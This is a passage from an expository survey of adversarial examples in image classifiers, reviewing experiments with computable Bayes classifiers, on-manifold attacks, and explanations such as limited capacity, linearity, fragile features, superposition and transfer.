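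Fitting the training data exactly is not always harmful, even under attack. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) cites a proof that adversarially trained linear classifiers can overfit and still come close to the lowest possible ordinary and robust error when perturbations are moderate.

These remedies would not be enough to make a network robust if the labels were already correct. Sanyal and colleagues found wrong labels in both MNIST and CIFAR-10, but they say removing them does not make a network robust, and they suspect that the features networks learn also contribute to the vulnerability. The ordinary network in the concentric-spheres experiment had adversarial samples even though all its training labels were correct.

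## Experiments in which the true or optimal classifier is known

Nobody knows the Bayes error of a collection of natural photographs, or exactly where the true boundary between its classes runs. So when an attack makes a network misclassify a photograph, it is hard to tell whether the network had too few training examples, the label was uncertain from the start, or the attack changed the correct label. Even in adversarial training, the attack can change a picture's correct label. Bartoldson and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 picture that looks like a dog, a horse or something in between after their attack.

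Synthetic data remove these doubts because researchers who write the program that generates the images can compute every label, generate as many examples as they like, and tell which inputs lie on the data manifold. The concentric-spheres experiment had the same advantages, but people can look at a generated image and judge whether a classifier's mistake on it is understandable, which they can't do with a point in 500 dimensions.

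### Faces and digits with a computable Bayes classifier

Richardson and Weiss (2020), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, built realistic image collections for which they could calculate the Bayes classifier. They split a set of face photographs by an attribute, such as smiling or not smiling, and fitted a statistical model to each half. The model, a mixture of factor analyzers, covers a curved data manifold with many flat patches. To generate an image, it picks a patch and computes

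x = μ + Az + η,

where μ is the centre of the patch, z is a list of ten random numbers, A converts these numbers into changes along the patch, and η is a little independent noise in every pixel. Each patch is a Gaussian distribution, so the probability density of any image is easy to calculate.

They then drew new training and test images from the two models. For these images, the Bayes classifier picks whichever model gives the image the higher density. They made 12 collections of faces and three of handwritten digits. The images are somewhat blurred but realistic, and the Bayes classifier labels almost all of them correctly, so the irreducible error is close to zero.

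A Bayes classifier with almost no errors can still be easy to fool. Richardson and Weiss prove that the Bayes classifier is robust when the classes are symmetric, meaning that the noise η is equally small in both and the patches vary by the same amounts along their own directions. It then assigns each image to the class with the nearest patch. Let D be the smallest distance between patches of different classes. As in the theorem by Yang and colleagues on separated classes, a perturbation shorter than D/2 cannot change the predicted class, whatever the number of pixels.

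The Bayes classifier can be vulnerable when one class varies much less than the other in some direction. In an invented example, two classes with ten features are both centred at zero, and each feature has a standard deviation of 0.01 in one class and 1 in the other. The Bayes classifier assigns every input within 0.096 of the centre to the narrow class and makes less than one mistake in a trillion. A typical input from the narrow class is 0.031 from the centre, so an outward shift of 0.065 changes its label. That shift is small compared with the distance of a typical wide-class input from the centre, which is 3.1. Richardson and Weiss count any changed prediction as a successful attack, even though the wide class is more probable at the shifted position.

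They made symmetric and asymmetric versions of the collections. In the asymmetric version, each class had one extra component with much more noise than the others. For male and female faces, fooling the Bayes classifier took an average ℓ2 change of 3.3 in the symmetric version and 0.9 in the asymmetric version. When the average change was below 1.5, it was almost impossible to distinguish the altered faces from the originals. At around 3, the altered faces looked quite different.

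### The same data, different learners

Richardson and Weiss trained their classifiers on the symmetric collections, where the Bayes classifier is both accurate and robust. They compared a convolutional network with two support vector machines (SVMs), which look for the boundary with the widest margin between the training examples of the two classes. A linear SVM can only draw a flat boundary. An SVM with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel adds up votes from training examples, with nearby examples counting more, so its boundary can curve. The table gives the average ℓ2 change needed to fool each classifier:

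| Task | Bayes classifier | Convolutional network | Linear SVM | RBF SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling or not | 3.14 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 2.23 |
| Eyeglasses or not | 3.89 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 2.39 |
| Heavy makeup or not | 3.07 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 2.36 |
| 0 or 6 | 2.98 | 1.84 | 1.09 | 2.69 |
| 4 or 5 | 3.16 | 2.22 | 1.02 | 2.83 |

The network labelled at least 98% of the test images correctly in every collection, but it was always easier to fool than the Bayes classifier. This was true even in a toy problem where each class consisted of noisy copies of a single face. Adding layers or filters did not make the network more robust, and neither did increasing the training set to one million images. Richardson and Weiss also tried TRADES, the adversarial training method that Zhang, Xing and colleagues introduced with their decomposition of robust error. Only one setting produced a robust network, and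 its accuracy was much lower.

Irreducible error can't explain the network's vulnerability, because these collections have almost none and their Bayes classifier is robust. The RBF SVM's results are also evidence against a simple shortage of data, since it was trained on the same images and was much more robust. The network learned a fragile rule that was still consistent with a million images.

The comparison somewhat favors the RBF SVM. Its accuracy on the faces averaged 95%, against 99.7% for the network, so it may have given up accuracy to gain some of its robustness. But it classified every test image correctly in five of the collections, including the one with eyeglasses, and there it was still more than twice as hard to fool as the network. The attack on the SVM also failed on 22% of the eyeglasses images, although a thorough attack should always succeed when the size of the change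 is unlimited. The true distances to the RBF SVM's nearest mistakes may therefore be shorter than those in the table.

One million images might also be too few for a network. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) describes a setting in which a robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, but learning a robust one takes an exponential amount of data.

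### Sixty-six million labelled curves

*When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) approximates unlimited data with a much larger training set. The task is to decide whether a curve crosses itself. A list of 1,200 random numbers sets the sizes, frequencies and phases of 300 waves, and the sum of the waves traces the curve. A program computes 100 points along the curve, joins them with straight lines and checks whether any lines cross, which gives the correct label. It then draws a 60 by 60 pixel greyscale picture from the same points.

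A residual network trained on 66,355,200 pictures, each used only once, reached a test accuracy of 98.75%. That training set was about 55 times the size of ImageNet's. Test accuracy was 97.95% with about two million training pictures and 89.35% with about 33,000.

To find out whether the remaining mistakes were on difficult curves, they estimated each picture's distance from the true boundary. They changed the 1,200 numbers behind the picture in a direction likely to flip the correct label, using nine sizes of change from 0.01875 to 4.8, and ran the crossing check again after each change. The smallest change that flips the label is an upper limit on the distance. A second network, trained on a different family of curves, chose the direction, so that the tested network's errors would be less likely to distort the measurement.

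About 53% of the misclassified pictures were within 0.01875 of the true boundary, compared with 6% of all pictures. In many of the misclassified pictures, the crossing was hard to see. So with this much data, most ordinary mistakes were on curves that people would also find difficult.

Adversarial samples were still common. An attack on the pixels with an ℓ2 budget of 0.15, which is very hard to notice, reduced accuracy from 98.75% to 12.86%. It worked on both easy and difficult curves. The crossing check cannot label the altered pictures, because they no longer correspond to a list of 1,200 numbers. Kindermans and Staats kept the original labels, which is reasonable for changes this hard to notice.

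### Controlling the directions off the manifold

Kindermans and Staats then attacked the 1,200 numbers instead of the pixels. Every altered picture was still a drawing of a curve, so it stayed on the data manifold. After each attack, they reran the crossing check and counted a mistake only if the network disagreed with the new label. For example, if an attack opened a loop and the network changed its answer from "crossing" to "not crossing", they counted its answer as correct.

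Searching along the manifold raised the error rate from 1.25% to only 5.2%, even at the most effective of the nine attack sizes, compared with 87.1% for the attack on pixels. Larger changes to the curve worked less well, because they often changed the correct label too and could make the curve easier to classify. The misclassified curves found by this search were closer to the true boundary than typical curves, though not as close as the network's ordinary mistakes, and they looked ambiguous to people.

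In another experiment, they added random noise to the training pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.08 per pixel. The noise has a typical length of 0.08 × √3,600 = 4.8, which is 32 times the attacker's budget, so the attacked pictures lay well within the range of the new training data. After this training, the network's accuracy under the same attack on pixels rose from 12.9% to 92.84%.

Most of the remaining vulnerable pictures were about as close to the true boundary as ordinary mistakes, and their crossings were hard to see. A few were relatively far from it, and Kindermans and Staats say that these could still be considered truly adversarial. When they separated the successful perturbations into a part along the manifold and a part off it, most of the effect still came from the part off the manifold, even though the perturbations seemed to target meaningful parts of the curves.

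Training on tens of millions of correctly labelled curves did not make the network robust, but training on noisy copies largely did. If this counts as a shortage of data, the missing data are examples off the manifold.

### Ordinary error and the size of the training set

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) had already separated the two kinds of attack. For its FONTS dataset, a program takes the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces and randomly shifts, shears, scales and rotates them. The program is differentiable, so an attack can follow gradients through it and change a letter's shape or position without turning it into another letter. The paper calls the result an on-manifold adversarial example. An ordinary attack can instead change every pixel by up to 0.3.

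For each picture produced by an ordinary attack, they searched for the closest undamaged picture of the same letter in the same typeface. It was almost always the original, so the attacks had left the manifold at nearly a right angle. Their explanation is that training makes the loss about equally low everywhere on the manifold, so the quickest way to raise it is to leave. The angle alone is weak evidence for this, since a random change to 784 pixels would also be almost perpendicular to the six-dimensional manifold of one letter and typeface.

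In their main measurement, Stutz and colleagues varied the number of training pictures from 250 to 40,000 and trained five networks for each size. They recorded each network's test error and the success rate of both attacks, meaning the share of correctly classified pictures that the attack could make the network misclassify. As the training set grew, the test error and the on-manifold success rate fell together, while the success rate of the ordinary attack hardly changed.

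They repeated the comparison on EMNIST (handwritten characters), Fashion-MNIST and CelebA (celebrity faces), using trained image generators to approximate the unknown manifolds. On-manifold attacks again became less successful as test error fell, although the link was weaker on Fashion-MNIST, where the generator was less accurate. The success of ordinary attacks again hardly depended on test error.

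They conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalization errors, mistakes on inputs that could occur naturally. This fits the idea that adversarial samples are ordinary errors found by searching, but only for attacks that stay on the manifold. Such a search can still reveal far more errors than a random test. In the curve experiment, errors were about four times as common with the search.

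Nugent and Deng (2026), in *Procedural Adversarial Learning*, made such searches part of training. They wrote programs that generate scenes from 13 to 69 adjustable settings, such as lighting, layout and body pose, with exact answers for tasks such as finding a chair or estimating a person's pose. They designed the scenes to be solvable, so that the worst cases would be the model's failures and not ambiguous images. Even when a network trained on new, uniformly random scenes in every batch, a search through the settings found large errors. Training on difficult scenes selected by a search reduced the worst error found by a factor of 2.11 on average.

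These failures show that a model trained on unlimited random examples can still make serious errors on the manifold, probably because the difficult scenes are rare. They are not adversarial samples in the strict sense, because the search can change a scene by any amount.

### When more data do help

In the FONTS experiment, a larger training set reduced the success of ordinary attacks on networks that used adversarial training. The perturbed examples provided information about directions off the manifold, and more letters meant more starting points for perturbations. Stutz and colleagues also found that adversarial training could match normal training's accuracy on clean images with about 1.5 to 2 times as much data. Prach and Lampert report that the amount of training data was the main factor in robust performance on datasets such as CIFAR-10.

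More data can help ordinary training too if the data vary in every direction. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, study a problem in which a known list of weights, w, determines the correct label. An input's true score is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight. They call an attack consistent if it changes the learned classifier's answer without changing the true score, and so without changing the correct label.

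Suppose that the learned classifier has weights v, and let v⊥ be the part of v at right angles to w. A consistent attack can only use v⊥, because any movement along w changes the true score. The farthest it can move the learned score with an ℓ2 budget of ε is ε‖v⊥‖. It can therefore change the answer for an input x if and only if

ε‖v⊥‖ ≥ |v·x|.

If the inputs are normally distributed with a typical length of 1 in d dimensions, the share of vulnerable inputs is

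2Φ(ε√d sin θ) − 1,

where θ is the angle between v and w. When there is no label noise, the ordinary error is θ/π, with θ in radians. For 3,072 features and a budget of 0.1, the two shrink together as the learned weights improve:

| Cosine of the angle between learned and true weights | Ordinary error | Inputs open to a consistent attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4.5% | 57% |
| 0.999 | 1.4% | 20% |
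| 0.9999 | 0.5% | 6% |

In this problem, imperfect learning directly causes adversarial samples, and anything that brings the learned weights closer to the true ones removes these samples. The data also vary in every direction of the input space, so a larger training set can correct an error in any of the weights. When clean examples lie on a thin manifold, they cannot correct errors in the directions off it, which probably explains why larger training sets did not protect the normally trained networks in the letter experiment.

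The next table lists what each experiment with generated images ruled out or controlled:

| Experiment | Cause removed | What remained | Inference allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richardson and Weiss | Irreducible error | Networks much easier to fool than the Bayes classifier | Adversarial samples don't require overlapping classes |
| Kindermans and Staats, clean training | Wrong labels and most of the shortage of ordinary examples | 87% mistakes under an attack on pixels | More examples from the same distribution are not enough |
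| Kindermans and Staats, attack on the curves | Changes that leave the manifold | 5% mistakes, mostly on ambiguous curves | Most of the vulnerability depends on leaving the manifold |
| Kindermans and Staats, noisy training | Lack of training examples near the manifold | 7% mistakes, mostly near the true boundary | Examples that cover the attacker's reach can remove most of the vulnerability |
| Stutz and colleagues | Much of the ordinary error, through larger training sets | Ordinary attacks about as successful as before | A lower test error need not make a network more robust |

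### From synthetic to natural images

To test how closely their generated faces resembled real ones, Richardson and Weiss trained networks on the generated faces and measured their accuracy on real photographs. It was on average five percentage points lower than that of networks trained on real photographs. They also trained all the classifiers on real faces and on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. The convolutional networks and linear SVMs were again vulnerable and the RBF SVMs much less so, but on CIFAR-10 the RBF SVMs' accuracy was on average 7% lower than the networks'. Since nobody knows the Bayes classifier for these photographs, we cannot tell from the real-image results whether a classifier could have been as robust as the SVM and as accurate as the network.

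Noisy training works less well on larger pictures and on photographs. Kindermans and Staats doubled the width and height of their pictures, which raised the network's ordinary accuracy to 99.59%. After noisy training, accuracy under attack was 96.50% at the old budget of 0.15 but 88.52% at 0.30, which allows the same average change per pixel as before. They expect the method to need more and more data as resolution increases, because the space around the manifold grows quickly. Ford and colleagues had found that noisy training helped only moderately on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The labels of photographs are also less certain than those of curves. For example, one ImageNet picture prominently shows both a dog and a pile of cherries.

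Newer generative models allow more realistic tests. A normalizing flow is a network that converts random Gaussian numbers into an image through exactly reversible steps. To calculate an image's density, researchers run the steps backwards and correct for how much each one stretches or squeezes the space. *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality* (2021) calculates the Bayes error for simple Gaussian classes and then uses a flow to turn them into images, which leaves the Bayes error unchanged because the transformation is reversible. The transformation does change distances, so two image collections can have the same Bayes error but very different distances between their classes. This is another reason why irreducible error alone cannot determine robustness.

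*Beyond the Loss Curve* (Khorasani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate flow model for each class of animal photographs (cats, dogs and wild animals), then generated 50,000 images whose label probabilities are known exactly. The Bayes error on these images was 0.23%. Five kinds of network had error rates between 1.97% and 3.02%, so about nine tenths of their mistakes came from imperfect learning. On a generated version of ImageNet with small images, the Bayes error was 4.03%.

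They also measured how far the networks' predicted probabilities were from the exact ones. As the training set grew from 100 to 40,000 images, this gap shrank from 0.160 to 0.026 for a residual network, but only from 0.131 to 0.117 for a vision transformer. The same increase in data can therefore reduce excess error much more in one network than in another.

Khorasani and colleagues tested their networks with random noise but not with adversarial attacks. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 reduced accuracy from about 97% to 77%. By Ford and colleagues' reasoning, this suggests that the networks misclassify some inputs close to the clean images, but measuring how close would require an attack.

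A flow would suit such a test because it assigns a density to every possible image, including one with added static. Researchers could therefore recalculate the label probabilities after an attack on the pixels, which was impossible with the curves. The result would depend on how well the flow models fine detail, and the generated animals had only 56% to 69% of the pixel-level texture variation of real photographs. The recalculated label could also differ from a person's judgement, because even the exact Bayes classifier for a realistic image model can switch labels after a change that people barely notice, as the asymmetric faces showed.

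## Other causes: limited capacity, hard computation and fragile features

Richardson and Weiss's convolutional networks were much easier to fool than the Bayes classifier, and neither irreducible error nor a simple shortage of ordinary examples explains why. Other proposed causes are rules that are too simple, robust rules that are too hard to find, the shape of the learned function, and fragile patterns that do predict the label.

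Adversarial samples often transfer, meaning that a sample made to fool one network also fools another, even one trained on different images. This helps to tell these explanations apart, because chance errors from separate training sets would not transfer. Samples that transfer must therefore come from something the networks share.

### Rules that are too simple

Papernot and colleagues prove two theorems about limited capacity in their *SoK* survey. Let L be the lowest expected loss that any rule in a family can have on ordinary inputs. Suppose that an attack is so effective that even the rule in the family that copes with it best has a loss of L + α on the attacked inputs. If an attacker is present with probability q, every rule in the family has an expected loss of at least

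(1 − q)L + q(L + α) = L + qα.

Choosing at random among several rules does not help, because the expected loss is then only the average of their losses. The second theorem concerns a richer family, whose best rule has a loss at least β lower, with or without the attack. Some rule in that family has an expected loss below L + qα − β.

In the packing plant, the best cut-off has an error rate of 14%. Suppose that on one day in four, a dishonest supplier sends only fruit with readings between 0.8 and 1. Half of it is usually fit for sale and half too soft, and no cut-off gets more than half of it right. So α is 36 percentage points, q is 0.25, and no cut-off can have an average error rate below 14% + 9% = 23%. A rule with both a lower and an upper limit has an error rate of 5% whether or not the supplier cheats. (The theorem promises only a figure below 14%, because on ordinary fruit the richer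 family gains just 9 points.)

The gain isn't guaranteed in practice. A supplier who studies the new rule may find an attack that works against the richer family, and the first theorem would then apply to that family too. Papernot and colleagues also assume enough data to find the best rule, and a richer family needs more. Their theorems set no limit on how much the attacker changes an input, so they also cover many changes in test conditions that involve no adversarial samples.

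*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) describes a set of pictures that each contain one line, either vertical or horizontal. Pictures with a vertical line are slightly brighter, by an amount a at every pixel, and pictures with a horizontal line are darker by the same amount. A linear classifier cannot recognise the line's direction, but it can label every picture correctly by adding up the brightness of all the pixels. If there are d pixels, an ℓ2 change of a√d is enough to fool it, and no other linear classifier with zero error is more robust. With four pixels and a = 0.05, that is a change of 0.1, whereas turning a vertical line into a horizontal one takes about 1.4. A quadratic classifier can detect the line's direction by multiplying pixel values together, so fooling it takes a change that visibly alters the line.

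With four pixels, only four pictures are possible, so a training set can include them all, and every label is certain. The linear classifier also has no excess error. Its weakness appears only under attack, so ordinary approximation error does not measure it.

Limited capacity is a less convincing explanation for adversarial samples in deep networks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, point out that a network with enough hidden units can represent a robust function, although training may not find it. Schmidt and colleagues' network classified nearly all its training photographs correctly under attack. Adding layers to Richardson and Weiss's networks did not make them more robust.

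### Robust rules that are hard to find

*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* lists four possible reasons why every known algorithm produces vulnerable classifiers:

1. No robust classifier exists.
2. Finding one takes too much training data.
3. The data are sufficient, but finding one takes too much computation.
4. Nobody has found the right algorithm yet.

People seem to be robust classifiers with low error rates, which is evidence against the claim that no such classifier exists. The paper also proves that learning a robust classifier from a list of candidates takes relatively few examples, which is evidence against the claim that robust learning needs too much data. Its main result shows that learning a robust classifier can instead require too much computation.

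The proof concerns algorithms that use statistical queries. Each query returns the average of some quantity over the data distribution, with a small error, and the algorithm has no access to individual examples. Many learning methods work this way, including gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights according to an average over examples.

A few examples can determine an answer that is still hard to find using average accuracy. Suppose the label of a random string of 100 bits depends on whether the number of ones in certain secret positions is odd or even. There are about 10³⁰ possible sets of positions, and each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong ones, so slightly more than 100 examples usually leave only the right set. But a guess that is wrong about one position predicts the label correctly half the time, the same as a guess that is wrong about fifty, so an algorithm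 can't use average accuracy to measure how close a wrong guess is.

The paper hides two well-separated classes in a similar way. It starts with Gaussian noise in d dimensions, chooses a few directions at random, and places the classes along them so that many of their averages match those of ordinary noise. A learner that knew these directions could separate the classes even under large perturbations, and the number of examples needed to learn a robust rule grows only polynomially with d. But a learner restricted to statistical queries needs exponentially many of them to learn a robust rule, even if the perturbations are small and the answers are exponentially precise. Without an attacker, a simple linear rule is accurate and easy to learn.

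An algorithm that examines individual examples could avoid this limit. For example, it can solve the bit puzzle as a system of linear equations. The paper notes that the only problems where this is known to work involve equations of this kind, and its own problem does not appear to be one of them.

The theorem shows that such problems exist, but not that recognising photographs is one of them. On the generated faces, the RBF support vector machine efficiently found a much more robust rule than the networks did, so greater robustness was computationally feasible there. On CIFAR-10, the best robust accuracy was below 50% when the paper appeared in 2018 and later reached 73.71%. The early failures were therefore at least partly due to weaker methods and less data. Any failure caused by hard computation would be a form of optimisation error, measured by robust error instead of ordinary error.

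### Small changes that add up

Szegedy and colleagues had suspected that deep networks were vulnerable because they were highly non-linear. Goodfellow and colleagues argued the opposite. If w is a linear classifier's list of weights and η is the perturbation, the score changes from w·x to

w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η.

The most effective ℓ∞ attack, as in Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian model, shifts every feature by ε in the direction given by the sign of its weight. With n features and an average absolute weight of m, this changes the score by εmn. For m = 0.01, the same shift of ε = 8/255 per value changes the score by 0.25 for an MNIST digit with 784 pixels, but by 47 for an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 colour values.

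Modern networks are nonlinear, but designers build them from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea with a one-step attack. It calculates how the loss depends on each pixel, then shifts every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, the attack made a linear classifier misclassify 99.9% of images and a deep network 89.4%. The deep network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. When the researchers increased ε along the attack direction, the network's scores changed almost linearly and the wrong answer persisted over a wide range of ε, a pattern that isolated pockets of error would not produce.

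Tanay and Griffin object that the original score w·x can also grow in proportion to n, which keeps the attack's relative effect the same. This is why enlarging the handwritten digits did not make their linear classifier easier to fool. But the original score grows this fast only if the extra features carry as much signal as the old ones and the weights match that signal. In Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian model, the weights contained much noise from the single training example, and the attack's effect outgrew the signal. Imperfect learning can therefore determine how much small changes add up to in a linear model.

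Tanay and Griffin also showed that linearity alone is not sufficient to cause adversarial samples, by constructing a problem in which a linear classifier has none. The left half of every picture is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learned to ignore the left half and give all the pixels on the right about the same weight. To reach the classifier's decision boundary, an attacker has to turn the right half grey, and then a person can't tell the class either.

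A direct test counts against the strict version of the theory. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning they divide the input space into regions and compute a linear function within each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that images and their adversarial versions lie in different regions, and that the attack direction crosses more regions than a random direction does. The network could still be close to linear between an image and its adversarial version if its slope changes little between regions, which would explain why a one-step attack works so well.

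### How fitting noise tilts the boundary

In Tanay and Griffin's account, the boundary tilts until it runs close to the data. They calculate that this tilting can have little effect on accuracy. Suppose the data have a variance of 1 in the direction that separates the classes and one millionth in another direction. Increasing the boundary's tilt towards the second direction from 9 to 81 degrees changes the predicted label of only 0.2% of the data, but brings a typical input about six times closer to the boundary.

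To see what causes a tilt, they replaced 5% of the black-and-white pictures with pure noise. Half of these random pictures are bound to be misclassified, so the irreducible error is 2.5%. A regularised linear classifier left some of the random pictures misclassified, and its weights stayed within 3 degrees of the line joining the average pictures of the two classes. Without regularisation, the classifier fitted every training picture and its weights turned 87 degrees away from that line. An attacker could then fool it, as attackers can fool deep networks, with a barely visible change that looked like static.

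Finite data and irreducible error together cause these adversarial samples. The random pictures give the classifier something meaningless to memorise, and it can fit them exactly only because they are few enough relative to the number of pixels. Tanay and Griffin suspect that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason.

Their results on real digits complicate this explanation. When they rescaled the pixels of handwritten 3s and 7s to have equal variance before training, the test error fell slightly, to 1.2%, but the weight vector was 86 degrees from the line between the class averages. A boundary can therefore tilt steeply without the loss of accuracy that usually signals overfitting.

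*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training works by removing the tilt of the decision boundary. In its experiments, training against stronger attacks brought adversarial samples closer to the data manifold, as one would expect if the boundary became more nearly perpendicular to the manifold.

### Useful patterns that people cannot see

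A network may also be vulnerable because it has learned features that do predict the label. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function f of the input, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y of −1 and +1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. A useful feature is robust if this average stays positive when an attacker alters every input to make y·f(x) as small as possible, and non-robust otherwise.

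The Gaussian example with one strong feature and 144 weak ones contains both kinds. On this scale, an attack with a budget of 0.1σ lowers the usefulness of the strong feature from 0.85 to 0.80 and that of each weak feature from 0.10 to zero. The Bayes classifier uses all 145 features, and with more data a network would only learn to use them better.

To find out whether photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set with apparently wrong labels:

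1. They trained an ordinary network.
2. For each training image, they chose a new class and added a small perturbation that made the network assign the image to that class.
3. They gave the altered image the new class as its label. To a person, a picture labelled "dog" might still show a cat.
4. They trained a new network from scratch on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

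They chose the new class either at random or by a fixed rule that sent all images of one class to the same other class. The new networks classified many ordinary photographs correctly:

| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new class chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

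Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) explain in *Discussion and Author Responses* why the results for the fixed rule are the strongest evidence. With random classes, the perturbation might slightly strengthen a visible feature of the new class, and a network could learn from that. Under the fixed rule, the visible features consistently point to the wrong class. If all the cats are labelled "dog", a network that relies on what people see will call real cats dogs and score close to zero. To reach 43.7% accuracy on ten classes, the network must have learned from patterns in the perturbations that also occur in ordinary photographs.

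Test accuracy is a narrow measure of usefulness. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether these patterns are real features. If they were, we would expect a network to learn good general representations of images from them alone.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial samples carry no such patterns. His attack pushes one network towards a wrong class while keeping the predictions of ten others correct. It fooled the target network 98.6% of the time, almost as often as a standard attack. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with these samples, the new network labelled 2.5% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 23.7% for standard samples of the same size.

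Nakkiran also showed that overfitting noisy data can make a network vulnerable even when the data contain no fragile features. He generated 10,000 pictures that were almost entirely black or white, with a little pixel noise and 10% of the labels flipped. A simple linear rule can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel on these pictures. A residual network was also robust after one pass through the data, but once it had fitted 99.9% of the training labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel could flip its answer on almost every test picture. The result required both the pixel noise and the flipped labels. According to Engstrom and colleagues, networks do not become vulnerable on these pictures without label noise or overfitting.

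Engstrom and colleagues accept that adversarial samples can come from both imperfect learning and useful fragile features. They had argued only that fixing the faults of imperfect learning would not be enough to eliminate adversarial samples, because those features would remain. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes the two kinds of sample and calls those that do not use fragile features "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one particular set of weights.

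### Features that interfere inside a network

Researchers have more recently looked for the cause in how networks store features. A layer with 512 numbers can represent 512 features in directions at right angles to one another. Networks often have to represent more features than that, so the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. Activating one feature then slightly activates others. This does little harm on natural inputs, where few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many together. If 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.05 raises the reading of the target by 0.5.

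Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in small networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. When they made each feature active less often, the networks stored more features and generally became easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced both the overlap between features and the vulnerability. In ResNet18, a real image network, an attack raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351. But Gorton and Lewis could not change the overlap in ResNet18 directly, so they could not show that it causes the vulnerability there.

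*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) used a task whose correct label can be computed. Each input contains evidence for several classes, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence. When the network had to represent the classes in fewer dimensions than there were classes, their representations overlapped. Attacks then succeeded, and they closely followed the direction predicted from the overlaps. When there was a dimension for each class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial samples, because every change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct answer.

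They then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and limited the size of the layer before the output. For each successful attack, they measured how the scores of the classes not involved in the attack shifted, and compared these shifts with those predicted from the overlaps. The correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. Some of the high correlation is expected, because an attack can move in few directions in a two-dimensional layer. Attacks still succeeded with ten dimensions, so overlap between the output classes cannot be the only cause. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. Superposition is a form of limited capacity inside the network, and adding training examples does not add dimensions.

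### Which explanations predict transfer?

Several experiments connect transfer to what networks have in common. Goodfellow and colleagues found that when a deep network and a linear classifier both misclassified an attacked digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. Independent errors spread evenly over the nine other digits would agree about 11% of the time. A radial basis function network, which is less linear, agreed with the deep network 54.3% of the time when both were wrong. Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that networks resemble the linear classifier for the same task, whose weights are similar whichever sample of the data it is trained on.

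Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on images altered to fool a ResNet-50 and relabelled by the fixed rule. The designs that learned more from these images were also fooled more often by attacks made for the ResNet-50. This fits the idea that transfer depends on shared fragile features, although five designs are a small sample. Nakkiran's results also fit this idea. A new network learned almost nothing useful from his samples, and they fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for standard samples.

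Superposition can make attacks transfer between networks if the data force the networks to arrange their features alike. In Stevinson and colleagues' artificial task, independent features led to different arrangements in each network, and 5% of attacks transferred. When features occurred together in pairs, 33% transferred. When correlations linked all the classes, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98% transferred.

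Transfer between networks trained on the same images is weaker evidence against the data-shortage explanation, because those networks share every gap and every wrong label. Nakkiran's networks differed only in their random starting weights and other chance events of training. The harder fact to explain is Szegedy and colleagues' finding that adversarial samples transfer between networks trained on separate sets of images. The explanations differ in what they predict for that case:

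| Cause | Transfer between separate training sets | Relation to imperfect learning |
|---|---|---|
| Chance errors or memorised label noise | Little | Estimation error |
| A family of rules that is too simple | Yes, within the same family | Approximation error, though sometimes visible only under attack |
| Hard computation | No clear prediction | Optimisation error under attack |
| Nearly linear functions | Yes, if the weights are similar | Makes errors in the weights more harmful |
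| Useful fragile features | Yes | Can compete with it |
| Interference between features | Yes, if the data fix the arrangement | Limited capacity inside the network |

Irreducible error would also cause some transfer, since every network has trouble with ambiguous pictures. But people would find those pictures ambiguous too, and most adversarial samples look clear to them.

Fragile features are an alternative explanation to imperfect learning only when the best possible classifier needs them. The 144 weak features in the Gaussian example meet this condition, because ignoring them raises the ordinary error. The brightness of Fawzi and colleagues' pictures does not, because the direction of the line already determines the label. A classifier that relies on brightness has learned a worse rule than others with the same accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues' experiment shows that networks use fragile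 features in photographs, but it doesn't show how many of them a classifier needs to be accurate.
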